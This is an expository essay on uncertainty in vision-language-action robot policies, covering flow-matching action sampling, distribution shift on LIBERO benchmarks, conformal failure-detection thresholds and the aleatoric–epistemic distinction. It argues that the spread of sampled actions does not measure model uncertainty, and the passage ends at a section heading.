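# Model uncertainty and action variability in robot policies under distribution shift

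## How a robot policy produces actions, and what distribution shift changes

A robot policy is the function that maps what a robot observes to what it does. In current robot learning, this function is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers θ that training adjusts. Many recent policies are also partly random, so the same camera image can produce different motions, such as passing a cup on the left or on the right. A policy can be uncertain because several actions are reasonable or because its training data did not determine what the action should be. Engineers often treat the spread of a policy's motions as its uncertainty, but that spread need not reflect the second kind. The distinction matters most when a robot encounters situations that its training data did not cover.

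### From demonstrations to actions

Most of these policies learn by imitation, using a method called behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and each moment of each demonstration is recorded as a pair of what the robot observed and what the person made it do next. Training adjusts the network's weights until its output for each recorded observation is close to the recorded action. For an observation that was not recorded, the policy still outputs whatever action the fitted weights give, but training has not directly constrained that action.

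A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy of this sort that starts from a network already trained on images and text, and takes a written instruction along with the camera images. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) trained one, *π0*, on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. For each decision, π0 takes two or three camera images, an instruction and the robot's current joint angles. A vision-language network of 3 billion parameters processes these inputs, and a smaller network, the "action expert", uses the result to produce the next 50 actions at once, a sequence called an action chunk. At π0's top control rate of 50 actions a second, one chunk covers one second of motion. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk and takes new images, and the policy decides again.

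Chunk lengths vary a good deal. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran π0.5, a successor to π0, with simulated chunks of ten actions and executed all ten before the next decision. Their notation for one decision amounts to

a = π_θ(o; z)

where o is the observation, a the chunk, and z the random input, or generation noise. So three things fix the action: the observation, the weights and the noise.

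### Turning noise into an action chunk

π0 and π0.5 produce their chunks by flow matching. The sampler starts from random numbers and moves them, in small steps, towards something a demonstrator might have done. What training supplies is the direction of each step.

To train it, take a recorded chunk a and a vector ε of Gaussian noise of the same size, and mix them: x = (1 − t)ε + t·a, for a random t between 0 and 1. At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise and at t = 1 it is the recorded chunk. As t grows, x moves along a straight line with velocity a − ε. The network receives x, t and the observation, and training penalises the squared difference between its output u(x, t) and that velocity. Many such lines pass through the same point, and no single output can match them all, so the best the network can do is to learn their average. (Both *Two-Stage Post-Training for Flow-Based Embodied Foundation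 Models* (2026) and *ScaleVLA* (2026) give the target as a − ε. Black and colleagues print it with the opposite sign, which contradicts their own path and is presumably a slip.)

At run time the procedure is short:

1. Draw z from a standard Gaussian. Set x = z and t = 0.
2. Compute the velocity u(x, t) for the current observation.
3. Update x ← x + Δt·u(x, t), and increase t by Δt.
4. Return to step 2 until t = 1. The final x is the action chunk.

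This is Euler's method for following a velocity field. π0 takes ten steps, with Δt = 0.1. ScaleVLA, a model of 552 billion parameters, takes four and runs its compute-heavy backbone only once per chunk, because the observation stays the same throughout. All the randomness comes from drawing z in step 1, and the rest of the computation is deterministic.

A toy case shows what z does. Let the action be a single number, and suppose half the demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). The ideal velocity then has a closed form:

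u(x, t) = [tanh(t·x / (1 − t)²) − x] / (1 − t)

When the sampler starts at z = 0.5 and takes ten steps, x first moves inwards, to about 0.35 at t = 0.4, because both answers are still possible and their average is zero. The tanh term then shifts towards the right-hand answer, and x rises to 1. A start at −0.5 mirrors this path and ends at −1. The starting noise determines the side, and the sampler avoids the average of the two answers, which would hit the obstacle.

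Not every VLA works like this. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) presents OpenVLA-OFT, which uses a deterministic regression head, a small output network that produces a chunk of eight actions in one pass without z. Training minimises the mean absolute difference from the demonstrated actions. This is a poor objective in the toy case because, with an even split, every answer between −1 and +1 has the same average error, including a straight line into the obstacle. On the paper's benchmark, however, the regression version succeeded in 95.3% of runs and an otherwise similar diffusion version (diffusion is a close relative of flow matching) in 95.4%. The regression head took about 0.07 seconds per chunk, compared with 1.9 seconds for fifty diffusion steps. Kim and colleagues conclude that a large enough model can fit the data with plain regression, but it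 may also be that the demonstrations seldom disagreed. A deterministic head always returns the same action for a given observation, so the spread of its repeated outputs is zero wherever the robot is.

### What changes outside the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a policy's training data and those it encounters in use. Much of it comes from outside the policy. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) points out that users give robots new tasks, objects change in appearance and rooms get rearranged.

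A robot policy also creates distribution shift through its own actions, which, unlike an image classifier's predictions, help to determine its next input. If the gripper closes a centimetre off and tips the cup, the next image shows the cup at an angle that appears in no demonstration. The policy's output is less reliable there, so its next error is likely to be larger. Clean demonstrations make this worse because, as Black and colleagues note, they rarely contain mistakes, so the policy doesn't learn to recover from them. Their remedy is to mix in lower-quality data from which it can learn recovery.

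A simulated task of 520 steps takes 52 decisions with chunks of ten actions. If each decision carried an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, the robot would finish only 59% of the time. Even that estimate is optimistic if one error makes the next more likely. Chunks help by reducing the number of decisions. When Kim and colleagues introduced them, together with a faster decoding method, success on long tasks rose from 53.7% to 86.5%, a gain they attribute partly to fewer compounding errors. However, the robot does not react to new images while it carries out a chunk.

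Most experiments on this subject use LIBERO, a simulation benchmark in which a single robot arm moves household objects. Its four commonly used suites vary the spatial layout, the objects, the goal, and (in LIBERO-10, also called LIBERO-Long) the length and variety of the tasks. Each suite has ten tasks and 500 demonstrations. LIBERO is a weak test of generalisation. *APT* (2026) classes it as an in-distribution evaluation because training and testing share the same tasks, objects and instruction templates.

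Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, made the test harder. They describe a task by its instruction, its objects, its surroundings, the distribution of starting states and the condition for success, and then change one ingredient at a time. Three of their shifts matter most here:

- A position shift moves objects to new places, for instance a cup relative to a plate.
- An environment shift replaces the surroundings, such as the main table with a kitchen table.
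- An object shift changes an object's colour, texture or size and leaves its identity alone, so that a red cup becomes a blue one.

π0.5 averages 97% on ordinary LIBERO. The table shows its success rates after each shift, in percent. The first four columns are Lee and Har's measurements, with 500 runs in each cell. The last two compare their average with the one that follows from the public leaderboard of Zhou and colleagues.

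| Shift | Spatial suite | Object suite | Goal suite | LIBERO-10 | Average, Lee and Har | Average, Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 43.8 | 21.0 | 32.8 | 11.0 | 27 | 21 |
| Environment | 42.2 | 75.8 | 51.6 | 70.8 | 60 | 53 |
| Object | 97.8 | 93.6 | 84.8 | 66.6 | 86 | 96 |

Moving objects harms performance far more than recolouring them does. In one failure that Lee and Har illustrate, the robot grasps the bowl correctly and then sets it down where the plate used to be. The two groups' figures differ by more than chance would explain (67% against 92% on LIBERO-10 with changed objects), presumably because their trained models or set-ups differ. Comparisons are therefore safest within one group's runs.

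Distribution shift can occur even when the scene stays the same. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) keeps every task unchanged and alters only the robot's hardware and set-up, including camera mounting, calibration, control rate and table height. Across nine recent VLAs, success fell from 93% to 51% at the highest severity.

### Raising an alarm

With failure rates like these, a robot needs a way to detect when a run (one attempt at a task) is going wrong. A runtime failure detector computes a score at each time step, with higher scores when failure looks more likely, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. In *SAFE* (2025), a detector that uses a VLA's internal features, the robot then aborts or a person takes over. Almost any quantity can serve as the score, including the spread of sampled actions. The threshold is set separately, and split conformal prediction is a common way to do it.

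Lee and Har's version is easy to follow. They take 50 successful runs under ordinary conditions, kept apart from the runs used to fit any detector. They average the score over the last five readings to smooth it, and record the highest value that each run reaches. They then sort the 50 peaks and, for a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, pick the one at position

k = ⌈(50 + 1) × 0.95⌉ = 49

counting from the lowest. So the threshold is the second-highest peak. The reasoning is about ranks. If a new successful run comes from the same source as the 50, its peak is equally likely to fall anywhere in the combined order of 51, and it exceeds the threshold only by landing in the top two places. The chance of that is 2 in 51, or 3.9%. No assumption about the shape of the scores is necessary.

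The argument does require exchangeability, which means that the new run and the calibration runs must be interchangeable, as if someone had shuffled them together. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms only on successful runs under conditions like those of the calibration runs, and it no longer holds after a distribution shift. Even without a shift, it doesn't guarantee how many failures the detector will catch. Lee and Har use the same threshold on the shifted tasks and say that performance there has to be tested empirically. Because a shift can change how quickly the robot gets through a task, they also keep the threshold constant during the run, whereas *SAFE* varies it over time.

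Two measures describe how well a detector performs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Suppose the score peaks at 0.9 and 0.4 in two failed runs, and at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in three successful ones. The failed run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the score tends to be higher on successful runs.

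Balanced accuracy measures the alarm itself, at the chosen threshold. It is the average of two fractions: the share of failed runs that set off the alarm, and the share of successful runs that do not. Plain accuracy would mislead. π0.5 succeeded in 97.8% of the runs with changed objects in the spatial suite, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 97.8% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. (That suite had only 11 failures in 500 runs, which makes any figure for it rather shaky.)

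A detector can have a high AUROC but low balanced accuracy. If a new kitchen raised every run's score by the same amount, the ranking of the runs would not change, so neither would the AUROC. But if the increase were large enough, all runs, successful or failed, would score above the old threshold, and balanced accuracy would drop to 0.5.

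## Ignorance and chance as two sources of uncertainty

Probability has long meant either the stable frequency of an event over many repetitions or a person's degree of belief. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), which draws on Ian Hacking's 1975 history of the subject, connects "aleatoric" (from the Latin for dice) with the frequency meaning and "epistemic" (from the Greek for knowledge) with the belief meaning. In 1980 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a rule linking the two, under which someone who knows that an event has a 30% chance, and has no inside information about how it turned out, should believe in it to degree 0.3. Someone who does not know the chance has to average over the possible chances, weighting each by its plausibility, and this averaging discards information.

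### Two urns with the same odds

In a 1961 paper on betting, Daniel Ellsberg compared an urn holding equal numbers of red and black balls with an urn whose mixture the bettor did not know. He reported that many people preferred to bet on the known mixture. In an extreme version of his comparison, a half-red urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, while a one-colour urn holds 100 balls that are either all red or all black, and nothing suggests which. The chance of drawing red from the half-red urn is 1/2. For the one-colour urn it is either 0 or 1, but the average over the two possibilities is also 1/2, so the odds on the next ball are the same for both urns.

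Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show the same thing with coins. The probability of heads is 1/2 both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin whose bias is completely unknown, because averaging over the possible biases discards the information that the bias is unknown.

A second draw brings the difference back. Draw a ball, return it, shake the urn and draw again. If a fraction f of the balls is red, the two colours match with probability

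f² + (1 − f)²

The match probability is 1/2 for the half-red urn and 1 for the one-colour urn, where f is either 0 or 1. It is 2/3 for an urn whose red fraction is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Once an urn's contents are known, its draws are independent. The first ball is evidence about the second only for someone who does not know the contents. So when a single ball has even odds of being red, a match probability above 1/2 is a sign of ignorance.

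The test works only if both balls come from the same urn. If we draw one ball from each of a thousand one-colour urns, with each urn's colour chosen by a separate coin toss, about half the balls will be red, just as if all thousand had come from the half-red urn.

Earthquake engineers have made a mistake of this form. Their hazard models require an estimate of how much ground shaking at one site varies across earthquakes. According to *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis without the Ergodic Assumption*, the usual estimate comes mainly from differences between many recording stations in a small number of well-recorded earthquakes. But the ground beneath a site changes little between earthquakes. To the extent that it controls the shaking, differences between sites do not measure how shaking varies over time at one site.

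### Definitions

Let o be a stated set of observations and a the quantity in doubt, for instance the action that a demonstrator would take next. Some true distribution p(a | o) describes how a varies among all the situations that look like o. Then:

- Aleatoric uncertainty at o is the uncertainty about a that someone would still have after learning p(a | o) exactly.
- Epistemic uncertainty at o is uncertainty about p(a | o) itself.

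*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, makes the same distinction. Once p(a | o) is known, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even if several outcomes are still possible. Uncertainty is purely aleatoric for the half-red urn and purely epistemic for the one-colour urn. The urn with a completely unknown fraction involves both kinds.

Many papers instead classify uncertainty as epistemic if more data would reduce it and aleatoric if not. This criterion agrees with the definitions if the extra data includes situations like o and the model class (the set of functions the network can represent) contains the true function. If either condition fails, the criterion can give the wrong label or no clear label.

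### Reducible by what?

Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it before anybody looks. More training data, such as a record of a million earlier tosses, would not help predict the result, so by that test the uncertainty is aleatoric. But the coin has already landed, and lifting the hand would reveal the result. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of methods for assessing earthquake hazard, classes the uncertainty as aleatory (the engineers' spelling) before the toss and epistemic after it, and notes that a rational person would bet the same way both times. Even the classification before the toss is open to dispute, since full knowledge of the coin's physical state would allow a better prediction than chance, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out.

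The output of a pseudo-random number generator looks random but involves no chance. Anyone who knows the algorithm and the seed (the number that starts it) can compute every later value. Whether data helps depends on the learner's assumptions. A learner that treats the outputs as independent draws will never learn to predict the next one, however many it has seen. One that knows the algorithm can, in principle, try seeds until one reproduces the observed outputs. The generation noise z in a robot policy comes from such a generator. An engineer who fixes the seed can therefore know the policy's next action in advance, but this doesn't help them judge whether the action is right.

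Suppose a box hides a mug from a robot's only camera, and the mug stands to the left of centre in half of all such scenes and to the right in the other half. A thousand more demonstrations through the same camera will confirm the even split but won't reduce the uncertainty about where the mug is. A second camera that can see behind the box removes that uncertainty by changing o, the set of observations on which the definition depends. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes of points that overlap when described by one feature and separate cleanly when described by two. They add that a learner with more features needs more data. The second camera therefore lowers aleatoric uncertainty but, at least for a time, raises epistemic uncertainty.

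How much uncertainty is attributed to ignorance rather than chance can depend on the model, even when the total is about the same. The National Academies panel compares two models of earthquakes at a site in the eastern United States. One treats earthquakes as random events with a constant rate. The other assumes individual faults whose number, position and state of stress are uncertain. Because little is known about these faults, the total uncertainty about future earthquakes is about the same in both models, but far more of it counts as epistemic in the fault model.

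Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a smaller example, which also works with coins. Someone tosses two fair coins and covers both. Knowing how the first landed would not help anyone guess the second. A friend then peeks and reports only whether the two match. The second coin is as uncertain as before, but learning the first would now settle it. Relative to the first coin, the friend's report has changed the uncertainty about the second from purely aleatoric to purely epistemic.

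In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller thinks gathering data or refining the model could reduce it, and aleatory if not. They hold that the terms are unambiguous only within a stated model of analysis.

#### When more of the same data never helps

Young's main argument is about the coverage condition, which matters most for robots. Suppose there are two kinds of examples. A learner trains only on examples of kind 0, whose labels are fair coin flips, and then has to predict the label of an example of kind 1. Every example of kind 1 has the same label, a hidden bit J that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Examples of kind 0 carry no information about J, so the learner's uncertainty stays at one bit however many it sees. None of this uncertainty is aleatoric, because anyone who knew J could predict the label with certainty.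 A single training example of kind 1 would remove this uncertainty.

A robot could face the same problem with drawers. Suppose that every demonstration shows a drawer with a handle, and the robot meets one without, which opens either by a push or by a pull on its lower edge. If the two designs have nothing informative in common, more demonstrations with handles won't help the robot learn how the new drawer opens, but one demonstration on the new drawer will show it. Römer and colleagues make a similar point when they write that reducing epistemic uncertainty takes new data and, importantly, the right data.

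Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how data is acquired, and proposes three categories in place of two: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce. Young also covers training sets that include a few informative examples, such as handleless drawers, as real ones may. If a share η of the examples is informative, a set of n examples is nearly useless for reducing the uncertainty unless η is at least about 1/n. For example, if one demonstration in 10,000 is informative, a set of 1,000 would contain none 90% of the time.

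The construction is artificial in that kinds 0 and 1 share nothing. A network pretrained on a wide range of images may well transfer something it learned from one drawer to another. The proof does not show how much would transfer, so experiments would have to measure it.

#### When the model class is wrong

The other condition concerns the model class. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish the best possible function, the best function in the chosen class, and the function learned from the training data. They call the gap between the first two "model uncertainty" and the gap between the last two "approximation uncertainty". Unlimited data closes only the second gap. Robotics papers use the terms differently. Römer and colleagues, for example, use "model uncertainty" as another name for epistemic uncertainty. In a policy with a fixed architecture, this is uncertainty about which weights, or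 which function, the training data support, so it corresponds to Hüllermeier and Waegeman's approximation uncertainty.

Researchers disagree about how to classify the error that a poor model class leaves behind. More data will not remove it, which suggests that it is aleatoric, but a better architecture would, which suggests that it is epistemic. The definitions above favour calling it epistemic, since the error concerns p(a | o), not chance. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, also treat it as epistemic and argue that methods which represent uncertainty as a distribution over possible predictions tend to miss it. This error may matter less for large networks. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think that a deep network is flexible enough to nearly eliminate it, although the network's approximation uncertainty tends to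 be high, especially where data are sparse.

### Sorting a robot's uncertainties

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) classifies uncertainty as aleatoric when it comes from random contact outcomes or from a task having several valid solutions, and as epistemic when it comes from sparse demonstrations. The other labels in the table follow from the definitions, assuming a robot that has fixed sensors and cannot ask questions.

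| Source | Label | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators choose different routes | Aleatoric | Recording whatever decided the choice, or telling everyone to take one route |
| Sensor noise | Aleatoric | A better sensor, or several readings of the same scene |
| Random contact outcomes | Aleatoric | Measuring what decides them, such as friction or grip force |
| Ambiguous instruction | Aleatoric | Asking the user |
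| Too few demonstrations | Epistemic | Demonstrations of the situation in question |
| Model class that cannot fit the task | Epistemic | A different architecture |

The demonstrators' routes are a matter of chance only relative to what the robot records. If left-handed people always go around the cup on the left and right-handed people on the right, a policy that receives the demonstrator's handedness as an input has no uncertainty about the route.

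The two-draw test separates sensor noise from calibration error, which are easy to confuse. If each reading of a cup's position has an independent error of about 2 mm, the average of 100 readings is off by about 0.2 mm. But if the camera is 2 mm out of place, all 100 readings have the same error, and averaging doesn't reduce it. The offset is a single unknown fact common to every draw, like the colour of the one-colour urn.

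The size of the noise also has to be estimated. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, use the example of wind on a building. The wind is random, but engineers know its long-term statistics only from historical records, so Li and colleagues classify the model of that randomness as epistemic.

Contact can make the outcome of a task uncertain without making the current action uncertain. A cup may slip when the gripper closes, which affects whether the task succeeds, yet every demonstrator might close the gripper in exactly the same way. A policy could predict with high confidence what a person would do and still have a one in five chance of dropping the cup. It must therefore be clear whether any given score concerns the action or the outcome.

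The ambiguous instruction is the entry whose classification changes most easily. A robot might be told to put the mug away in a kitchen with two mugs, by people who mean either mug equally often. No number of demonstrations will remove the uncertainty if the robot has to act on those words alone, but if it can ask which mug is meant, the answer can. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci discuss the same problem for chatbots in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. The uncertainty about the answer can be called aleatoric given only the conversation so far, or equally well epistemic, because the chatbot could always ask another question. In *Position* (2025), the same three authors argue that two categories are too few for language-model agents that talk with a user.

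A model class that cannot fit the task is the only source of epistemic uncertainty that more demonstrations will not remove. For example, a deterministic regression head like that of Kim and colleagues cannot represent two routes past an obstacle, however many demonstrations it learns from.

### The dispute over the dichotomy

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, want to replace the dichotomy because each term is used for too many quantities. Researchers have used "epistemic uncertainty" for the spread of plausible weights, for the information that the next outcome would give about the weights, and for how much unlimited new data would sharpen the predictions. These quantities can differ widely. For instance, if many settings of the weights produce the same action, a large spread of weights has little effect on what the robot does. "Aleatoric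 uncertainty" has meant the variability of the training data, the variability of the test data, and the variability that the current model predicts. The predicted variability can be far from the true variability if the model was fitted to only ten examples.

To show that the last problem matters, they used models simple enough for exact calculation and trained them on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, with 50 random seeds each. With few examples, the standard information-based measure of epistemic uncertainty poorly predicted how much the predictions would sharpen in the long run. The error shrank as the data grew, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the measure when data are scarce.

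One alternative to dividing uncertainty into ignorance and chance starts from a decision. It defines uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker should expect when acting as well as current beliefs allow, and the reducible part as the expected fall in that loss as new data arrive. Calculating the reducible part requires specifying a loss function, a learning method and a policy for acquiring data.

How much uncertainty matters depends on the loss function. In the earlier toy case, demonstrators split evenly between −1 and +1 to avoid the obstacle. If the loss is the squared distance from what the demonstrator did, the best single answer is 0 and the expected loss is 1, the variance of the two routes. If the loss is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, either route gives an expected loss of 0. The demonstrations therefore leave a good deal of uncertainty about what a person would do, but that uncertainty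 doesn't matter for avoiding the obstacle.

Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the terms but insist that anyone who uses them define them. Their best example of the need for this is, in effect, the one-colour urn. Suppose a learner has narrowed its hypotheses to two, one giving an outcome probability 0 and the other probability 1. If epistemic uncertainty is disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, it is at its maximum. If it depends on how many hypotheses remain, it is close to its minimum, because only two are left. Under a third definition, distance from the training data, it depends on how many examples lay nearby.

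For a robot, disagreement seems the better measure. It would be odd to report almost no uncertainty when two functions fit the demonstrations equally well and one of them steers into the obstacle. The two-draw test ranks the cases in the same order, with a match probability of 1 for the two extreme hypotheses and 2/3 for complete ignorance of the fraction.

The blog post also reports empirical results from Mucsányi and colleagues, who compared twelve methods' estimates of the two uncertainties and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Scores labeled "aleatoric" detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as scores labeled "epistemic". This is strong evidence against the estimators but weaker evidence against the distinction, since two bad estimators can agree closely even when the quantities they are meant to measure differ. Kirchhof and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that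 the entanglement also exists in theory, because a learner that does not know p(a | o) does not know how much chance it contains either. They are right, so estimates of aleatoric uncertainty deserve little trust where data are missing. But aleatoric uncertainty can still be well defined when its size is unknown.

An older and more fundamental objection comes from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who held that there is only one kind of uncertainty, lack of knowledge. The National Academies panel concludes that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts his view. Yet de Finetti's best-known theorem shows that if the order of an endless series of draws makes no difference to a person's beliefs, those beliefs have the same form as beliefs about independent draws from an urn with a fixed but unknown mixture. Someone who denies that chance exists can therefore still tell the two urns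 apart by how much one draw changes what they expect from the next.

Whether the difference matters depends on whether one can learn more. If someone is offered £1 for naming the colour of a single ball, a guess wins half the time with either urn. A free draw before the guess doesn't improve the odds with the half-red urn, but it guarantees a win with the one-colour urn, where it is therefore worth 50p. The National Academies panel takes a similar position on buildings. If estimates of the hazard will not change during a project's lifetime, the owner needs only the average hazard. If new knowledge might push the estimate above a legal limit and force an expensive retrofit, the owner should plan for that possibility from the start.

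The same reasoning supports distinguishing ignorance from chance in robots, relative to a stated model and decision. A robot deciding only whether to stop may not need the distinction, since the risk of dropping a cup is a reason to stop whatever its source. Keller and colleagues observe that a system that declines its most uncertain cases makes fewer errors on the rest, even if the declined cases were merely ambiguous. An engineer choosing which demonstrations to collect next does need the distinction, because another hundred recordings of people passing the cup on both sides would leave the policy's actions split between the two sides.

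## Why the spread of sampled actions is not the model's uncertainty

The sampling variability of a generative policy does not measure what the training data left undetermined. An engineer with one trained policy can measure this variability at any moment by keeping the observation and the weights fixed, redrawing the noise z a few times and seeing how much the resulting actions differ. This takes no further training and no record of past failures, which makes it an appealing substitute for a measure of the model's uncertainty.

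### Scoring the spread

The simplest score is based on the variance across sampled action chunks. For each observation, Lee and Har draw five chunks from π0.5, each from its own z. A chunk holds ten actions of seven numbers each: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. For each of the 70 numbers, they compute the variance across the five chunks, then average the 70 variances. The equivalent score in *SAFE* uses ten chunks and adds the variances instead of averaging them.

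Variance is a poor guide when a task has several good solutions. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, point out that a policy trained on varied demonstrations can produce very different actions for the same observation in a run that succeeds. Their failure detector, FIPER, therefore uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is, regardless of how far apart the possible outcomes lie. They call the score action-chunk entropy, or ACE. (Lee and Har expand the same initials as "Action Conditional Entropy".) The calculation has four steps:

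1. Draw a batch of action chunks for the current observation, and work out where each action would put the end of the robot's arm.
2. For each future step, divide the region that these positions span into cells. The width of a cell is a fixed fraction of the range of motion in successful calibration runs.
3. Find the share p_c of the positions that falls in each cell c, and compute −Σ p_c log₂ p_c.
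4. Add up the entropies of all the steps in the chunk.

Suppose we sample ten positions along a single axis, divided into cells 0.2 wide. If five samples are at −1 and five at +1, the variance is 1 and the entropy is 1 bit. If the ten samples are spread evenly from −1 to +1, the variance drops to about 0.41 but the entropy rises to 3.3 bits, because every sample has a cell to itself. Variance is therefore higher for a clean choice between two routes than for no clear route at all, whereas entropy is lower, which is the more sensible order. Entropy needs a reasonable number of samples, though, since five can never give more than log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, per step.

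Some policies output discrete actions and have no z. OpenVLA, the model from which Kim and colleagues built OpenVLA-OFT, divides each of the seven action dimensions into 256 bins and gives every bin a probability. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes the entropy of those probabilities for each dimension at each time step. The entropy ranges from 0, when one bin has all the probability, to 8 bits, when all 256 bins are equally likely. The network outputs the probabilities directly, so repeated sampling is unnecessary. But like the other two scores, the entropy describes the distribution from which one network, with one set of weights, draws its action.

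### Two parts of the total

The training data D may leave many settings of the weights plausible. The posterior, p(θ | D), is the probability distribution over the weights given the data. If we repeatedly draw a set of weights from the posterior and run the policy on the same observation with those weights and a fresh z, the resulting actions follow the posterior predictive distribution, which is the average of the action distributions of all plausible policies.

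These actions vary because z changes and because the weights change. If a is a single number, the law of total variance separates the two contributions:

Var(a | o, D) = E_θ[Var(a | o, θ)] + Var_θ(E[a | o, θ])

The left-hand side is the total variance. The first term on the right is the within-model variance, the variance under a single set of weights, averaged over the posterior. The second is the between-model variance, which measures how far apart the plausible policies' mean actions are. To see why the two terms add up to the total, let m(θ) be the mean action under weights θ. The average of a² under those weights is Var(a | o, θ) + m(θ)². If we average this over the posterior and subtract the square of the overall mean, we get the average of Var(a | o, θ) plus the variance of m(θ).

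Lee and Har label the within-model term aleatoric and the between-model term epistemic. The aleatoric label is accurate only if the spread of actions under each plausible policy matches the real variation in what demonstrators do, which isn't always true.

A similar identity exists for entropy. Römer and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on flow-based VLAs, use it in the form

I(a; θ | o, D) = H(a | o, D) − E_θ[H(a | o, θ)]

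Here H(a | o, D) is the total entropy of the posterior predictive distribution. The term subtracted from it is the expected entropy, the average of the plausible policies' entropies. The difference, I, is the mutual information between the action and the weights. It is the number of bits we would learn, on average, about which weights produced an action by seeing that action. I is 0 if all plausible policies have the same action distribution, since the action then gives no information about the weights, and positive otherwise.

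### The argument, premise by premise

The case against reading sampling variability as model uncertainty needs four premises.

1. Model uncertainty at an observation o depends on how the action distribution p(a | o, θ) changes as θ ranges over the weights that the training data support.
2. Redrawing z keeps the weights at a single value, θ̂. All the sampled actions therefore come from p(a | o, θ̂).
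3. Any statistic of those samples, whether a variance, an entropy or something cleverer, depends only on p(a | o, θ̂) and on the luck of the draw. Taking more samples reduces the luck.
4. The same p(a | o, θ̂) is compatible with different posteriors. In one, the other plausible weights agree with θ̂ about what to do. In another, they contradict it.

So no statistic of one model's samples determines the between-model term, in either its variance or its entropy form.

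The first premise is a definition, and anyone who means something else by "uncertainty" can reject it. The second describes the procedure, and the third follows from the second. Only the fourth needs an example, which the next set of cases provides.

The samples do not *determine* the between-model term, but the two may still be correlated. This conclusion also applies only to samples. Other properties of a trained network, such as its internal features or its response to small changes in the weights, might well carry information about what the data covered.

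### Four cases with two models

Suppose training leaves exactly two models, A and B, equally plausible. A robot faces an obstacle and can go left (−1), straight on (0) or right (+1). The table splits the total variance and the total entropy (in bits) into their two parts for four combinations of behaviour.

| Case | Model A | Model B | Within-model variance | Between-model variance | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
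|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | −1 or +1, evenly | −1 or +1, evenly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (b) | Always −1 | Always +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (c) | Always −1 | Always −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (d) | −1 or +1, evenly | Always 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In both cases (a) and (b), the averaged prediction is left half the time and right half the time, so the total variance is 1 and the total entropy is 1 bit. The half-red urn and the one-colour urn likewise gave the same odds on the next ball. An engineer who has only model A and samples from it would measure a variance of 1 in case (a), where the two models agree completely, and 0 in case (b), where they always disagree. Using this variance as a measure of model uncertainty therefore ranks the two cases in the wrong order.

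Something like case (b) could happen with the drawer that has no handle. If two copies of a policy were trained on the same demonstrations of drawers with handles, one might always push this drawer and the other might always pull it. Sampling actions from only one copy would then show no uncertainty about how to open the drawer.

Cases (b) and (c) illustrate the fourth premise. Model A goes left every time in both, so no number of samples from it can distinguish them, even though the data determine the direction only in case (c). "Determine" here means only that the plausible models agree. They could all be wrong, for instance because their shared architecture cannot represent the right behaviour.

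Case (d) is a warning about the variance formula. Model A steers around the obstacle on a random side and model B drives straight into it, which is about as serious a disagreement as two policies can have. But the mean action is 0 for both, so the between-model variance is 0 as well. The entropy version does register the difference. The averaged prediction gives probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to the three actions, for a total entropy of 1.5 bits. Subtracting the expected entropy of 0.5 leaves 1 bit of mutual information, which makes sense because a single action is enough to identify the model: only B ever goes straight on. (A score that compares the two models' individual actions for the same z, instead of their means, would not be 0 here either.)

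Mutual information has the opposite weakness. If model A always output −1 and model B always output −0.99, one action would still identify the model, so the mutual information would be 1 bit. The between-model variance would be only 0.000025, and such a small difference would affect few household tasks. For a robot, it seems reasonable to care about both whether plausible policies differ and how far apart their actions are, but neither formula measures both.

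A deterministic policy such as OpenVLA-OFT is the extreme case because its sampling variability is always 0. Any uncertainty the data leave about the policy can only appear as differences between sets of weights.

### Spread can predict failure without measuring ignorance

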